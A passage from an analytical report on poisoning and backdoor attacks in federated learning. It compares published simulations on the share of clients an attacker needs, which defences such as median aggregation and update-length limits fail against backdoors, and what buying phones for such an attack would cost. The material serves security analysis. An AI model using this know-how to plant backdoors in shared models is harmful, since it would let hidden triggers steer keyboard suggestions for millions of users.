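With plain averaging, an attacker controlling 2 percent of clients, or 20 clients, already achieved most of the effect. Accuracy on ordinary images stayed around 84 percent. The defence helped at 2 percent but was nearly useless at 10 percent, so its value depends heavily on the disputed share of clients an attacker could control.

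A backdoor triggered by a small artificial pattern added to the image was harder to plant, and the attack failed completely unless the attacker could enlarge the updates.

Two percent is still 20 times the experts' ceiling for data poisoning and 200 times their ceiling for model poisoning. The lowest share that Chen and colleagues can test is one client out of 100. If the server draws ten clients per round, as in their example, that client takes part in a tenth of the rounds and supplies a tenth of the updates in each. In a Gboard cohort, by contrast, 1 percent would be about 65 phones in every round. A single client's backdoor might fade between the rounds it joins, or it might benefit from the client's larger share of the updates in those rounds. A simulation with 100 clients can't show which effect is stronger in a large system.

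Another of Shejwalkar's experiments suggests that lower shares could be enough. The attacker took part in every tenth round, starting at round 1,000, and edge-case backdoors were very effective even though the server limited the length of updates. If the attacker had one client in each of those rounds and the cohort was 50, the attacker supplied only 0.2 percent of all updates from then on, twice the ceiling for data poisoning. An attacker with this regular schedule is more reliable than one who depends on random selection. The attack was much less effective when each client adjusted the shared model to its own data after training.

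Several of the reassuring conclusions from the earlier simulations therefore apply only to untargeted attacks:

- Plain averaging with small cohorts holds up at the expert ceilings.
- A limit on the length of updates keeps the damage below one point at 1 percent.
- A cap on how much data each client contributes is enough to stop data poisoning.
- An attacker with less than 2 percent of clients has no effect on the Stack Overflow model.

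The researchers measured all of these by accuracy on ordinary inputs, which a successful backdoor barely changes. Being able to restore an earlier copy of the model doesn't help either, because the company sees no drop in accuracy that would prompt it to.

### Damage per dollar

Mozaffari and colleagues estimate both the damage and the cost of an attack. In their CIFAR10 simulation, an attacker who compromises 10 percent of clients reduces accuracy to 33.1 percent, even though the server uses the median instead of the average. At their price of $100 per usable client, the attack costs $10,000, which implies 100 compromised clients out of 1,000.

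Shejwalkar and colleagues reached 84.2 percent accuracy on CIFAR10 with the median, 1,000 clients and no attack. If that is a fair baseline, the attacker destroys about 51 points of accuracy at roughly $200 per point. The attack is cheap only because the population is tiny, since its cost depends on the number of clients the attacker controls and its damage depends on their share of the population. If the same share did the same damage in a population of three million, the attack would cost $30 million, or about $590,000 per point. In a population of a billion, it would cost $10 billion, or nearly $200 million per point.

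The cost of a damaging attack depends as much on the server's defence as on the size of the population. Buying enough phones to control 1 percent of a population of three million would cost about $758,000. The simulations suggest that this share would lower accuracy by less than one point if the server limits the length of updates. If the server uses plain averaging with no limit, 0.01 percent would be enough to disrupt about half of all rounds at Gboard's cohort size. The phones for that would cost $7,500, not counting whatever it takes to root them and pass attestation.

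A backdoor falls between the two. Controlling two percent of the same population would take about 61,000 bought phones, at a cost of $1.5 million. The attacker would get a model that works normally for almost everyone but does what the attacker wants on chosen inputs. A company or government with a specific aim, such as having a keyboard suggest a certain name, might well prefer that to a small loss of accuracy.
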